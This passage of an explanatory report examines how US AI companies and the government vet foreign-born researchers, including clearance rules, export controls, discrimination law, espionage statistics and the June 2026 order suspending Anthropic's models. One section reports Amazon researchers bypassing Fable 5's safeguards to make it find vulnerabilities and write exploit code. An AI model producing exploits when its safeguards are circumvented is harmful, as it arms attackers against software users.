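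Guideline B is the hardest guideline for the employee to satisfy. An adjudicator would probably find a heightened risk because the foreign state pays her parents' pensions and its security officers could visit them at any time. She could not use the mitigating condition for casual and infrequent contact, because she phones her parents every week.

Her best argument is that she has such "deep and longstanding relationships and loyalties" in the United States that she would resolve a conflict of interest in its favor. Ten years' residence helps only as far as it has produced ties such as a marriage, a home or a circle of friends. It would also help that her parents never worked for the army, the police or the Communist Party. Having no assets in China removes one means of pressure, but she could still be pressured through her parents.

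She might well get the clearance, but she could not count on it, because the Pentagon's appeal board for contractors has placed a heavy burden on applicants whose close relatives live in a country hostile to the United States. Small changes in the facts could decide the case. Reporting a suspicious message from a recruiter the day it arrived would count in her favour. If she had a cousin in the Chinese army, leaving him off her security form could hurt her more than the relationship itself, because adjudicators treat deliberate concealment as a separate problem.

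Judges have ruled both for and against applicants in foreign-influence cases. In a Department of Defense (2017) case, a judge granted access to sensitive information to an applicant with ties to Afghanistan, despite the government's concerns about foreign influence. Coacher (2022), an administrative judge, denied another applicant a clearance under Guideline B. That decision came nineteen months after the government stated its concerns. Both applicants had received the government's reasons in writing and a chance to answer them.

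### Staff without clearances and the deemed-export rule

Most people at AI companies work on commercial products and need no clearance. Directive 4 does not bind their employers, which could hire the researcher from Chengdu without asking about her parents. A company may use the guidelines for its most sensitive jobs, but it would have less information than an agency, which can search intelligence files for a relative's name. The company would rely on references, public records and whatever the applicant chooses to tell it.

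Export controls also cover what employees share within these companies. Under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's country. If an engineer in Austin explains a controlled chip-making process to an Iranian colleague in the same office, this counts as an export to Iran.

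The deemed-export rule does not count permanent residents, refugees or people granted asylum as foreign persons. Abdulrahman Alfozan, whom the FBI arrested over the recorder at OpenAI, is a permanent resident, according to his lawyers. If so, the rule would not have restricted what OpenAI could show him.

The rule covers only technology that the government controls, and published research is exempt. The rule is hard to apply to AI models. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published by Just Security in July 2026, Khawam and Schnabel argue that a model's answers can be controlled technology even when the model is not. An employee who tests whether an unreleased model will help design a weapon might receive controlled information that was never in any company file. File-access records would not show this, so Khawam and Schnabel advise companies to log employees' questions to internal models and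 the models' answers.

An employee may need a licence to work with controlled technology. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials check for signs that the technology might end up elsewhere. The employee must stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Companies can release some technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. The State Department has separate, stricter rules for military technology, and its policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

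### The order of 12 June 2026

The Commerce Department used export controls much more broadly in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners only. Three days later, the department ordered the company to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included its own foreign employees.

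Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. It could presumably have identified its foreign employees, though, since American employers must check that new staff can legally work.

Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, called the order the first export-control measure to target specific AI models. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued it, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The government did not publish the text. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the order's most likely legal basis. That law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction.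 The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but had never sent one covering every foreign national.

The order's text is secret, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which employees it covered. Chow described them as "foreign-born", but many foreign-born employees are US citizens, and Anthropic's statement refers to foreign nationals. If the department used its usual definition of a foreign person, the order would also have exempted permanent residents.

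The reported trigger was a way around Fable 5's safeguards, not a suspected employee. The letter gave no details of the concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration said it feared hostile actors could bypass the safeguards. The Pentagon raised Anthropic's foreign employees as a security concern in a separate dispute.

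Restricting access by nationality was a poor way to address this problem. An American hacker could use the same trick as a foreign one, and denying a French engineer access to the model would not repair its safeguards. But export law works through destinations and nationalities, so an official who used it to quickly restrict a model would end up restricting people by nationality.

Anthropic also disputed how serious the bypass was. It said that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so other researchers can check the claim. Anthropic then trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests.

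On 26 June, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. According to Bove, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change and wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. The published accounts of the settlement cover testing, safeguards and information-sharing, but not any change to how Anthropic vets its staff.

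### Discrimination law and its security exceptions

An AI company that stopped hiring Chinese citizens on its own initiative would risk violating two federal laws. The first, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, prohibits employers with at least 15 staff from discriminating by race or national origin, among other things. It protects both citizens and non-citizens working in the United States. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that national origin does not mean citizenship, so a preference for U.S. citizens is not automatically illegal under Title VII, but it is illegal if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. A company that rejected Chinese citizens but hired Canadian ones would have trouble defending its policy as a preference for U.S. citizens.

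The Immigration and Nationality Act separately bans discrimination by citizenship status in hiring and firing, but only for certain groups. Its coverage lines up closely with the deemed-export rule, as these four people born in China show:

| Person | Does the deemed-export rule apply? | Does the immigration act protect them from citizenship discrimination? |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalised US citizen | No | Yes |
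| Recent permanent resident | No | Yes, unless they delay applying for citizenship |
| Person with asylum | No | Yes |
| Engineer on a temporary work visa | Yes | No |

A company can therefore usually decline to sponsor work visas, though some courts let non-citizens sue under an older civil-rights law. It cannot reject the other three people in the table just because of concerns about export controls, since those controls do not apply to them.

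Both laws have security exceptions. Title VII lets an employer reject someone who does not meet a security requirement that a statute or executive order imposes on the job. The immigration act allows discrimination by citizenship when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, so a company can staff a classified contract with only citizens if the contract requires that. An executive's personal belief that Chinese engineers are risky would not qualify for either exception. During the 18 days of the June order, Anthropic was legally required to keep foreign nationals away from two models, but the order gave it no apparent grounds to dismiss employees who were foreign nationals.

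Employers have applied export rules too broadly. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's claims that its export checks discriminated against permanent residents, whom it had asked for foreign passports. The department sued SpaceX the same year, alleging that the company refused to hire refugees and people with asylum because it wrongly believed export law forbade hiring them. The department dropped the suit in February 2025, after a change of administration, so no court decided whether SpaceX had broken the law.

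A company that wants to ask employees about foreign contacts is safer asking everyone whose job carries the same risk. Suppose 40 employees can copy its model weights. The company could ask all of them whether a foreign official has contacted them. If it asked only the nine with Chinese names, it would invite a discrimination claim and miss any approach to the other 31.

### What companies do

AI companies have responded to the threat mostly by hiring investigators and limiting access. Anthropic reportedly made 33 counterintelligence hires in 2026, according to data from Revelio Labs, a workforce tracker. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine in 2025, and Nvidia hired 16, according to Ma. Most of the jobs paid between $200,000 and $500,000. The hiring figures do not show how many spies the companies faced or caught.

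Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article on the companies' recruitment, describes an OpenAI job advertisement for a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance. The investigator would piece together evidence from logs, access records, public information and interviews. The tools include software that collects security logs from across the company, software that watches for sensitive files leaving it, and software that learns each person's normal behaviour and flags changes. In early 2024 OpenAI advertised a more junior version of the job, which required three years' experience.

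Companies also divide their offices and projects so that fewer people can see each secret. OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" and keeps meeting rooms for visitors apart from private ones, according to a *Financial Times* investigation summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). At Meta, most staff cannot enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These divisions reduce the damage any one employee can do, whatever their nationality, but also make it harder for researchers to learn from each other.

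Anthropic tells applicants in a privacy notice that it may collect further information for vetting once it decides to offer them a job. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock-market listing that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there, and that foreign states or competitors might pressure employees after they joined. A check at hiring can catch a false identity but not pressure that begins years later. Anthropic also told the *Financial Times* that it monitors for insider risk.

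Huxiu reported that some security advisers recommend going further, by examining employees' social lives and finances and even giving them lie-detector tests. Federal law has barred most private employers from using lie detectors on job applicants since 1988. The government uses them for some clearances, but Directive 4 forbids officials to deny someone a clearance solely because of an examiner's reading of the charts.

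These controls are weakest at the top of a company. Huxiu noted that security teams have no veto over executives. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told *Fortune* that by the time a security officer raises concerns about an executive's relationship with a suspected spy, the executive may be too attached to listen. He advised companies to give other people a way to step in.

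### Matching the vetting to the access

Khawam and Schnabel want AI companies to judge employees by what they can reach and whom they deal with, instead of by nationality alone. They would adapt the technology control plans that chipmakers, defence contractors and universities have used for decades. Such a plan sets out in writing who may see controlled technology and under what conditions, and includes screening, training and regular self-checks. The depth of vetting would depend on the harm a person's access could cause:

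| What the employee can do | Proposed vetting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work, with no sensitive access | Check immigration status and government watchlists |
| Query unreleased models, or run tests of their weapons or hacking abilities | Review the person's substantive contacts with countries of concern |
| Move raw model weights or disable safeguards | Detailed questionnaire, factors from Directive 4 and continuing checks |

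The idea of "substantive contacts" comes from the State Department's arms rules, which apply it to employees of foreign companies that receive American defence technology. The term covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties there. Under those rules, nationality alone does not bar someone from access.

Opponents of broad exclusion argue mainly that the United States would lose people it depends on. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the country were born or educated abroad, by one 2023 estimate, and China is recruiting hard. A researcher whom an American company rejects may work on AI for a Chinese laboratory instead.

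California law makes the deeper checks difficult. A company that pays an outside firm to investigate an applicant must tell the applicant what the investigation covers, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the candidate. A foreign intelligence service could use it to learn what the investigators had noticed.

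Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government handle the sensitive part of vetting employees and send the company only a recommendation. The White House has already offered to help AI companies vet personnel. They also propose that Congress override the state's procedures for a small set of sensitive jobs.

This would protect the government's sources, but it could leave the employee worse off than someone seeking a clearance. Clearance applicants can respond to the government's reasons, but an engineer whose employer received a one-line warning from an agency might learn only that a promotion had gone to someone else. If the agency had confused two people with the same name, nobody at the company could correct the mistake. A fair version of the proposal would need an appeal, perhaps to a cleared reviewer who could see the evidence.

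The proposal is also less neutral about nationality than it appears. Almost any researcher who grew up in China has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, such as their parents. A review that treated every such contact as a warning would come close to excluding these researchers, which the proposal's supporters oppose. Because spies are rare, most of the people it flagged would be innocent.

Automating the review could make this worse. Navy Times (2026) reported that AI was being used to vet Pentagon-funded professors for ties to China, and that officials and academics were concerned that the software got the timing and nature of research partnerships wrong. David Cattler, who led the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency until September 2025, said such tools should help human analysts assess context and intent. Software that only matches names and institutions cannot determine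 whether a paper written with a colleague in Beijing in 2014 is relevant, and it may not be.

### Excluding nationals of rival states

Khawam and Schnabel, citing The Information, write that members of the administration considered a simpler rule that would bar foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models, but objections from the industry kept it out of an executive order in June 2026. A narrower version would exclude only citizens of rival states such as China and Russia.

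The case for excluding Chinese nationals rests on the Chinese state's power over people with a Chinese passport and family in China. It does not assume that most Chinese engineers are disloyal. American investigators can't interview an applicant's neighbours in Wuhan or trust the local records, so vetting may miss a past connection to the security services, and it can't detect pressure that hasn't been applied yet. Because nobody can take back stolen model weights, a single mistake could do more harm than losing years of work by the people excluded.

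Chinese intelligence has sought out people with Chinese backgrounds. In 2022 a jury in Chicago convicted Ji Chaoqun, a former engineering student, of acting as a Chinese agent. An intelligence officer had asked him for background reports on engineers and scientists of Chinese origin in the United States who might be recruited, some of whom worked for defence contractors. The US government also has a precedent for excluding people by citizenship. Since April 2025, it has generally barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of its nuclear-weapons laboratories unless they are permanent residents or have a waiver.

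These facts show why a foreign service might approach a Chinese engineer, but not how likely the engineer is to agree. The targets in Ji's case were people Chinese intelligence hoped to recruit, and being targeted is not misconduct. Excluding people by legal status also ignores whether they have family in China through whom they could be pressured. The researcher from Chengdu could keep her access because she is now an American, while a colleague with no close relatives left in China would lose his because his green card has not arrived.

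The rule would also miss Americans such as Ahmad Abouammo, and North Koreans posing as Americans. A weapons laboratory can lose some applicants more easily than a commercial company whose research teams already include many Chinese citizens. Removing them all at once would stop work in progress and leave people who know the company's methods looking for jobs elsewhere.

The strongest version would therefore cover only a few jobs, such as those with direct access to model weights, and would need a law or regulation behind it. Khawam and Schnabel themselves accept one limited exclusion. They expect companies to keep Chinese nationals away from tests that try to draw weapons information out of a model, because of the State Department's policy on licences.

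### Faster citizenship

Another response is to make it easier for trusted researchers to become US citizens. US law generally limits each country's share of employment-based green cards to 7%, so applicants from China and India often wait for years. Once they have a green card, they must usually wait another five years to apply for citizenship. While waiting for a green card, a Chinese researcher may depend on an American employer for a visa and on a Chinese consulate for a passport, and a foreign intelligence service can exploit both dependencies.

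A green card would end the deemed-export restrictions on a Chinese employee and make it easier for them to change jobs. American citizenship would also end their Chinese nationality under Chinese law, and with it the duty that China's intelligence law places on citizens. It would make them eligible for a security clearance, which lets the government investigate them far more thoroughly than an employer can. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, recommended giving green cards to foreigners who earn doctorates in science and technology at American universities.

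Congress has allowed shortcuts to citizenship before. Up to five people a year can naturalise after one year's residence if they have made an extraordinary contribution to national security or intelligence. From 2009, the armed forces also offered quick citizenship to recruits with scarce language or medical skills, and more than 10,000 people joined that way.

The military programme also shows the danger of a faster route. Ji Chaoqun enlisted through the programme in 2016 and falsely stated on his background form that he had had no contact with a foreign government in the previous seven years. The Pentagon stopped accepting recruits through the programme that year because it doubted its vetting. A faster route for AI researchers would attract foreign intelligence services for the same reason it would attract honest applicants, and the deemed-export rule would no longer apply to anyone who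 completed it.

Becoming a citizen could reduce a foreign government's legal power over a researcher, but that government could still apply pressure through family, such as parents living in Chengdu. The proposal to shorten the wait for citizenship makes most sense if applicants agree to a full background investigation in exchange, which would require more investigators.

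## Statistics on insiders and surveys of foreign-born researchers

Closer vetting of Chinese nationals, or a rule against hiring them, would affect a large share of AI researchers in the United States. Nobody has measured how many of those researchers work for a foreign service, so it is unclear whether either measure would catch many spies. Talent studies, records of caught spies, prosecutions and surveys give partial evidence.

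### How many leading researchers come from abroad

The most widely used figures come from MacroPolo (2020), the research arm of the Paulson Institute, which promotes ties between the United States and China. MacroPolo sampled 675 researchers whose papers were accepted in 2019 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about one paper in five, and recorded where each earned a first degree. Among those working at American institutions, 31% earned theirs in the United States, 27% in China and 11% each in India and Europe, according to Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* In a later Paulson study, the Chinese share was 38%, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

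Where someone earned their first degree is only a rough guide to where they come from and does not show their citizenship. The 27% includes naturalised Americans, permanent residents and students on temporary visas, whom export law treats differently. Someone who moved from Shanghai to Boston at 15 and went to college there counts as American. The sample also leaves out engineers who never publish, some of whom have access to model weights.

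*Voices of Innovation*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, estimates that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the country were born or educated abroad. It covers the people with the most papers, the most citations or the highest h-index, a score that combines the two. Most were late in their careers or retired, and about 74% held university posts when they published the work. The 70% figure is therefore more representative of eminent professors than of AI company staff.

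There is less evidence from the companies themselves. A *New York Times* report, reprinted in The Star as *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), noted that Meta's Superintelligence Lab began with 11 named researchers, all immigrants and seven born in China. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the government approved 219 Anthropic workers for H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled staff, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That total is not broken down by nationality and excludes foreign staff with green cards.

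### Why a screen for rare agents mostly flags innocent people

Suppose an AI company has 10,000 employees, five of whom work for a foreign intelligence service. The company introduces a screening test that flags 80% of agents and 5% of everyone else.

agents flagged: 5 × 80% = 4

other people flagged: 9,995 × 5% ≈ 500

share of flagged people who are agents: 4 ÷ 504 ≈ 0.8%

More than 99% of the people the screen flags are innocent, even though it is right about 95% of the time. This is because the base rate of agents is low. Innocent employees outnumber agents by about 2,000 to one, so even with a small error rate, the screen flags far more innocent employees than agents.

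All of these inputs are illustrative, and no published trial has measured how well such a screen finds agents. Changing the assumptions gives these results:

| Assumptions | Agents flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who are agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, one screen | 4 | 500 | 0.8% |
| 50 agents, one screen | 40 | 498 | 7.4% |
| 5 agents, two independent screens that must both flag a person | 3.2 on average | 25 | 11% |
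| 5 agents, 4 of them from China; the company flags everyone from China, 27% of staff | 4 | 2,696 | 0.15% |

A second screen removes most of the false alarms, but it also lets more agents through, nearly two of the five on average. It helps this much only if its errors are unrelated to the first screen's. A check for relatives in China and a check for frequent trips to China would mostly flag the same people, because people with family there often travel to visit them. A search for employees who open files unrelated to their jobs would add more to either check.

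The last row takes its 27% from the NeurIPS sample and assumes that four of the five agents come from China, an assumption that favors the screen. In that example, a Chinese employee is about three times as likely to be an agent as the average employee, yet 674 of every 675 people flagged are innocent. People who argue about nationality often cite only one of these two facts. The higher likelihood could justify some extra attention if it were true of real companies, but neither fact would justify treating a particular engineer as a suspect.

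Government screening faces the same problem with false alarms. Federal Times (2026) reported that before the Pentagon turned to software to vet the academics it funds, a watchdog found two people overseeing checks on 27,000 research awards for ties to adversaries. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of the awards, those two people would have about 1,350 false alarms to clear.

### What records of caught spies show

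The Pentagon's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) has kept a database of American spies for three decades. The version used in Herbig (2017), *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, covers 209 US citizens, 67 of whom began spying in 1990 or later. PERSEREC's staff worked mainly from press reports, books and court papers. They included some people who were never convicted, such as defectors and suspects who killed themselves before trial, if the evidence against them was clear.

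Of the 67 recent spies, 44 were born in the United States and 23 were naturalised. The naturalised share, 34%, had roughly doubled since the 1980s, while naturalised citizens made up under a tenth of all US citizens. Foreign birth therefore seems to help predict spying, but it is hard to say how much, because the database does not record how many naturalised citizens had access to secrets and never misused it. Prosecutors had also begun to charge more people with export violations and with acting as foreign agents, offences that often involve business or family abroad.

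Men made up 91% of the recent group in the same data, so screening for men would have caught many more spies than screening for naturalised citizens. No security officer would use such a screen, because it would flag most of the engineering staff.

Foreign ties were common among the recent spies and not confined to immigrants. Thirty-nine of the 67 had business or professional connections abroad, and 19 of those 39 were born in the United States. Thirty-one had foreign relatives.

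PERSEREC's coders also judged each person's main motive:

| Main motive | Share of the 67 recent spies |
|---|---|
| Money | 37% |
| Divided loyalties, a commitment to another country or cause | 35% |
| Disgruntlement, usually at work | 15% |
| Ingratiation with a friend, lover or handler | 10% |
| Recognition | 1% |
| Coercion | None |

Divided loyalties were at least part of the motive for 17 of the 23 naturalised spies and 13 of the 44 born in the United States. The coders often had to rely on what the spies said after their arrest, when they had reason to claim that they had wanted to help rather than to make money.

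Nobody in the database who began spying after 1979 did so mainly because of coercion, although the clearance rules put great weight on the risk of pressure on relatives abroad. Herbig suggests that blackmail became much less effective once relatives in Eastern Europe were free and homosexuality was more widely accepted. The Chinese state can still reach relatives in China, though. Matthew Olsen, then head of the Justice Department's national security division, described a case in which Chinese officials brought a man's elderly father to the United States to warn him that his family would be harmed if he did not return to China (Olsen, 2022, *Countering Nation-State Threats*). The officials were not asking him to spy, but the same threat could work on an engineer.

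Twenty-nine of the 67 recent spies, or 43%, held no security clearance when they began spying, so a clearance investigation would not have examined them. Sixty percent volunteered rather than being recruited, so an AI company that looks only for approaches by foreign officials would miss an employee who writes to an embassy.

The database includes no non-citizens, so Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets, would not appear in it, and neither would most engineers on work visas. It also stops in 2015, consists mostly of people who took government secrets, and contains only spies who were discovered.

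Nowrasteh (2021) wrote *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours freer immigration. He identified 1,485 people who spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019, of whom 890 were foreign-born, including 184 born in China. He estimated that a foreign-born resident was about six times as likely as a native-born American to be identified as a spy in a given year, but both chances were tiny, at about one in 2.2 million and one in 13.1 million.

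Nowrasteh's definition of a spy is very broad. Arms-export violations account for about two-thirds of the offences against the government. Of the spies, 172 were born in Mexico, and many of them sold weapons to drug cartels. Companies were the victims in only 16.3% of cases. His odds are also calculated for the whole population, most of whom have no secrets to steal. An AI company needs to know the rate of spying among people who can copy its files, which cannot be calculated from his data.

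CSIS's *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022) lists 152 incidents, 74% of them from 2010 to 2020. CSIS cautions that the increase may partly reflect more public reporting and a government more willing to name China. The list includes hacking from abroad, which no hiring rule would stop. It also leaves out spying for other countries, so it cannot show whether Chinese cases are unusually common.

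### The China Initiative in numbers

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in November 2018, saying "enough is enough". Thorp (2022) writes in *The China Initiative must end* that the government believed it had strong evidence of Chinese economic espionage against universities as well as companies. The programme's goals included speeding up trade-secret cases and developing a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", meaning researchers in laboratories and universities whom China might use to transfer technology. It also covered undeclared foreign agents and supply-chain threats.

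The Justice Department never defined which cases belonged to the programme. The fullest public count is one that *MIT Technology Review* compiled in December 2021:

| Measure | Count |
|---|---|
| Cases | 77 |
| Cases with a charge under the Economic Espionage Act | 19 |
| Individual defendants | 148 |
| Defendants of Chinese heritage | 130, or 88% |
| Defendants convicted by then | About a quarter |

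The other cases included hacking, export violations and, increasingly, "research integrity" cases, in which prosecutors accused academics of hiding from American grant agencies that they had Chinese funding or posts. Such concealment can be a crime, but it does not involve stealing secrets.

Many of the defendants who were not convicted were in China or still awaiting trial, so the table's conviction rate of a quarter does not mean that the rest were innocent. The government did worse in the research-integrity cases. Federal Times wrote that prosecutors dropped nearly all the charges against dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists. This slightly overstates the result, because some pleaded guilty. Thorp, the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, concluded that the programme had found very little evidence of trade secrets going to China.

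The 88% doesn't prove bias either, because a programme that looks for crimes benefiting China will find many defendants with links to China. A better test compares defendants charged under the same law, whatever country was involved. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (Kim, 2018) makes this comparison for the Economic Espionage Act, using defendants' names to estimate their ancestry. People with Chinese names made up 17% of those charged from 1997 to 2009 and 52% afterwards. About one in five Asian defendants was never proved guilty of spying or another serious crime, roughly twice the share among defendants with Western names.

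Kim acknowledged that real differences in offending could not be ruled out. More theft by people of Chinese descent would explain why prosecutors charged more of them, but it would not so easily explain why a larger share turned out not to be guilty. One would expect that result if investigators acted on weaker evidence. However, the numbers are small, and names are an unreliable guide to ancestry, since an American called Lee may or may not be of Chinese descent.

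The department ended the programme in February 2022. Announcing the decision, Olsen said that genuine national security concerns had driven the department's actions, and he did not concede that prosecutors had been biased. But he said that grouping cases under China's name had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to the country. He also cited warnings from scientists that the grant cases were frightening researchers away. He announced a replacement strategy covering China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others. His division would supervise the academic cases more closely and consider whether each had a real connection to national or economic security.

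Defenders of the initiative reply that its critics count convictions and ignore the threat. In January 2022 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said the bureau had more than 2,000 open investigations into Chinese efforts to steal information or technology. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025), a report for the technology think tank ITIF, calls insiders the most damaging route for Chinese economic espionage and points to programmes that recruit experts working abroad. Supporters can also argue that prosecutions made other researchers disclose their Chinese posts, which counts of convictions would not show. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to revive the initiative, but it did not become law.

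The argument about deterrence is plausible but untested. Wray's number is weaker support because an open investigation is evidence only of suspicion. As the screening example shows, an agency can suspect many people even when few of them are spies.

Some lawyers think the China Initiative has resumed unofficially. In June 2026 Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor now in private practice, told a panel that the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0" (Samson, 2026, *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*). Immigration lawyers and activists have made similar claims (Seth, 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*). Fisher said most of the investigations had not led to formal charges. If he is right, a count of criminal cases will miss most of the people affected.

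### Fear among scientists of Chinese descent

The main evidence on how these policies affected scientists is a 2023 study by Xie, Lin and colleagues, *Caught in the crossfire*. Between December 2021 and March 2022, they surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent online, in tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. Stanford Center on China’s Economy and Institutions' *Reverse Brain Drain?* summarises the answers:

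| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worried about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Had considered leaving the United States | 61% |
| Wanted to avoid applying for federal grants (asked of grant holders) | 45% |
| Felt afraid to conduct research | 42% |
| Wanted to contribute to US leadership in science and technology | 89% |

The most common reason for avoiding grants was fear that an error on a form might lead to legal liability, cited by 84% of the 445 people who planned to stop applying.

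The survey probably overstates how common these feelings were, because frightened or angry scientists had more reason to answer it. Two of its authors also chaired the research committee of an advocacy group for Asian American academics, according to Asian American Scholar Forum's *Report on Climate of Fear Among Asian-Origin Scientists and Researchers* (2023). The results also reflect several causes. Government investigations made 67% feel unsafe, but 65% cited anti-Asian hatred and violence, which had risen during the pandemic. None of the respondents worked mainly for an AI company. Still, if the true share who had considered leaving were half the reported share, it would be close to a third.

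Some evidence suggests that investigations affected researchers' work. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examined the National Institutes of Health's inquiries into researchers with foreign ties. Scientists who had previously worked with colleagues in China published less in the life sciences afterwards, and their papers had less impact. Two of the 12 scientists interviewed had lost their funding for several years during the inquiries.

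### How many have left

Because considering a move is much easier than making one, Xie and colleagues also tracked scientists with Chinese surnames who first published from an American institution and later gave an address abroad. Departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, with a 75% increase after the China Initiative began. The share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%.

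The increase in departures coincided with the initiative, but also with the pandemic and with Chinese universities offering better pay and equipment. The number of Chinese scientists in the United States was also growing, so some increase in departures was likely anyway. The totals do not give a departure rate without the number who stayed each year.

For AI, newer evidence is more reassuring about people already in the country. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the NeurIPS sample, which included 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Because the sample is small, the true share who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 92%. The ten who left for Chinese institutions included Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, one of the companies American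 agencies now accuse of distillation.

Fewer researchers may be coming to the United States. Among researchers sampled from NeurIPS, the share at American institutions fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while the share at Chinese institutions more than doubled to 28%. *Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain* (2024), from NSDPI, a University of Virginia institute, found that fewer leading AI researchers were staying in the United States after their training. This is consistent with the 87 out of 100, most of whom had settled before tensions were at their worst. Chinese students now give up less by staying in China than earlier students did.

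The Hoover Institution (2026) studied 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's main papers and found that more than half had never held a post outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States had returned home, and the length of their stay did not predict whether they returned. These figures show that China can build a strong laboratory largely from people who have never held a post abroad. They are much weaker evidence of how often Chinese researchers leave the United States, because the sample includes only people who worked on DeepSeek's models.

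### Lost talent against prevented theft

Dismissing everyone the first screen flagged would remove about 125 innocent employees for each agent, and excluding everyone from China would remove 674. Whether either policy could be worthwhile depends on how much one agent can take, which might be a great deal in the case of model weights.

East Germany's case suggests how large the gains from industrial espionage can be. Nowrasteh cites research by the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson, who linked the East German intelligence service's files to productivity in the industries it spied on. Without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. A few high-quality secrets accounted for most of the benefit. Nowrasteh stresses that the gains later faded because East German factories were too backward to use what the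 spies sent. That limit is less likely to apply to China, where a laboratory such as Moonshot AI could use a stolen training method immediately.

If a few thefts do most of the harm, it makes sense to concentrate security on the few places where they could happen. A rule that a second person must approve the copying of model weights applies to Americans and foreigners alike, so nobody has to guess who the agent is. Dismissing 500 people would be intolerable, but flagging them for a closer look at their download logs is acceptable, though the company would need to keep the flag from quietly blocking their promotions.

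Nationality rules also don't stop a foreign intelligence service from approaching other employees. In June 2026 the Justice Department shut down websites that allegedly belonged to a China-linked operation. The sites posed as consulting companies and offered paid research work to people with national security expertise, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *DOJ shutters alleged China-linked operation targeting current and former feds*. The operators wanted knowledge and access, which American-born staff also have.

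Researchers who leave a country can strengthen its rivals. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged Communist ties. The United States never charged him with spying, and in 1955 it let him go to China, where he led the development of the country's missiles. One such case cannot show how often this happens, just as one spy cannot show how common spying is, but a risk assessment should consider both kinds of loss.

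Nowrasteh concluded that the danger from foreign-born spies justified keeping out individuals who posed a threat, but not a general ban on immigration from China. His data end in 2019, before models as capable as today's existed, so preventing a theft may now be worth much more. But foreign-born researchers have also become more valuable, and no published estimate compares the two values for an AI company.

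Any such estimate would also have to account for the effect on reporting. Olsen warned that distrust of the Justice Department could damage security by alienating the communities that Beijing targets. The Google engineer approached at a New York gym reported the approach to the company's security team. An engineer who expects to lose a visa or a promotion for making such a report may stay silent.

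## The Pentagon's case against Anthropic in court

In March 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and began removing the company's Claude models from its systems. The designation is a formal finding that someone could use a supplier's product to sabotage, spy on or disrupt government systems. The dispute began over the limits Anthropic set on military use of Claude, not over its foreign staff. Its Chinese employees became part of the case two weeks after the designation, when a Pentagon official defended it in court.

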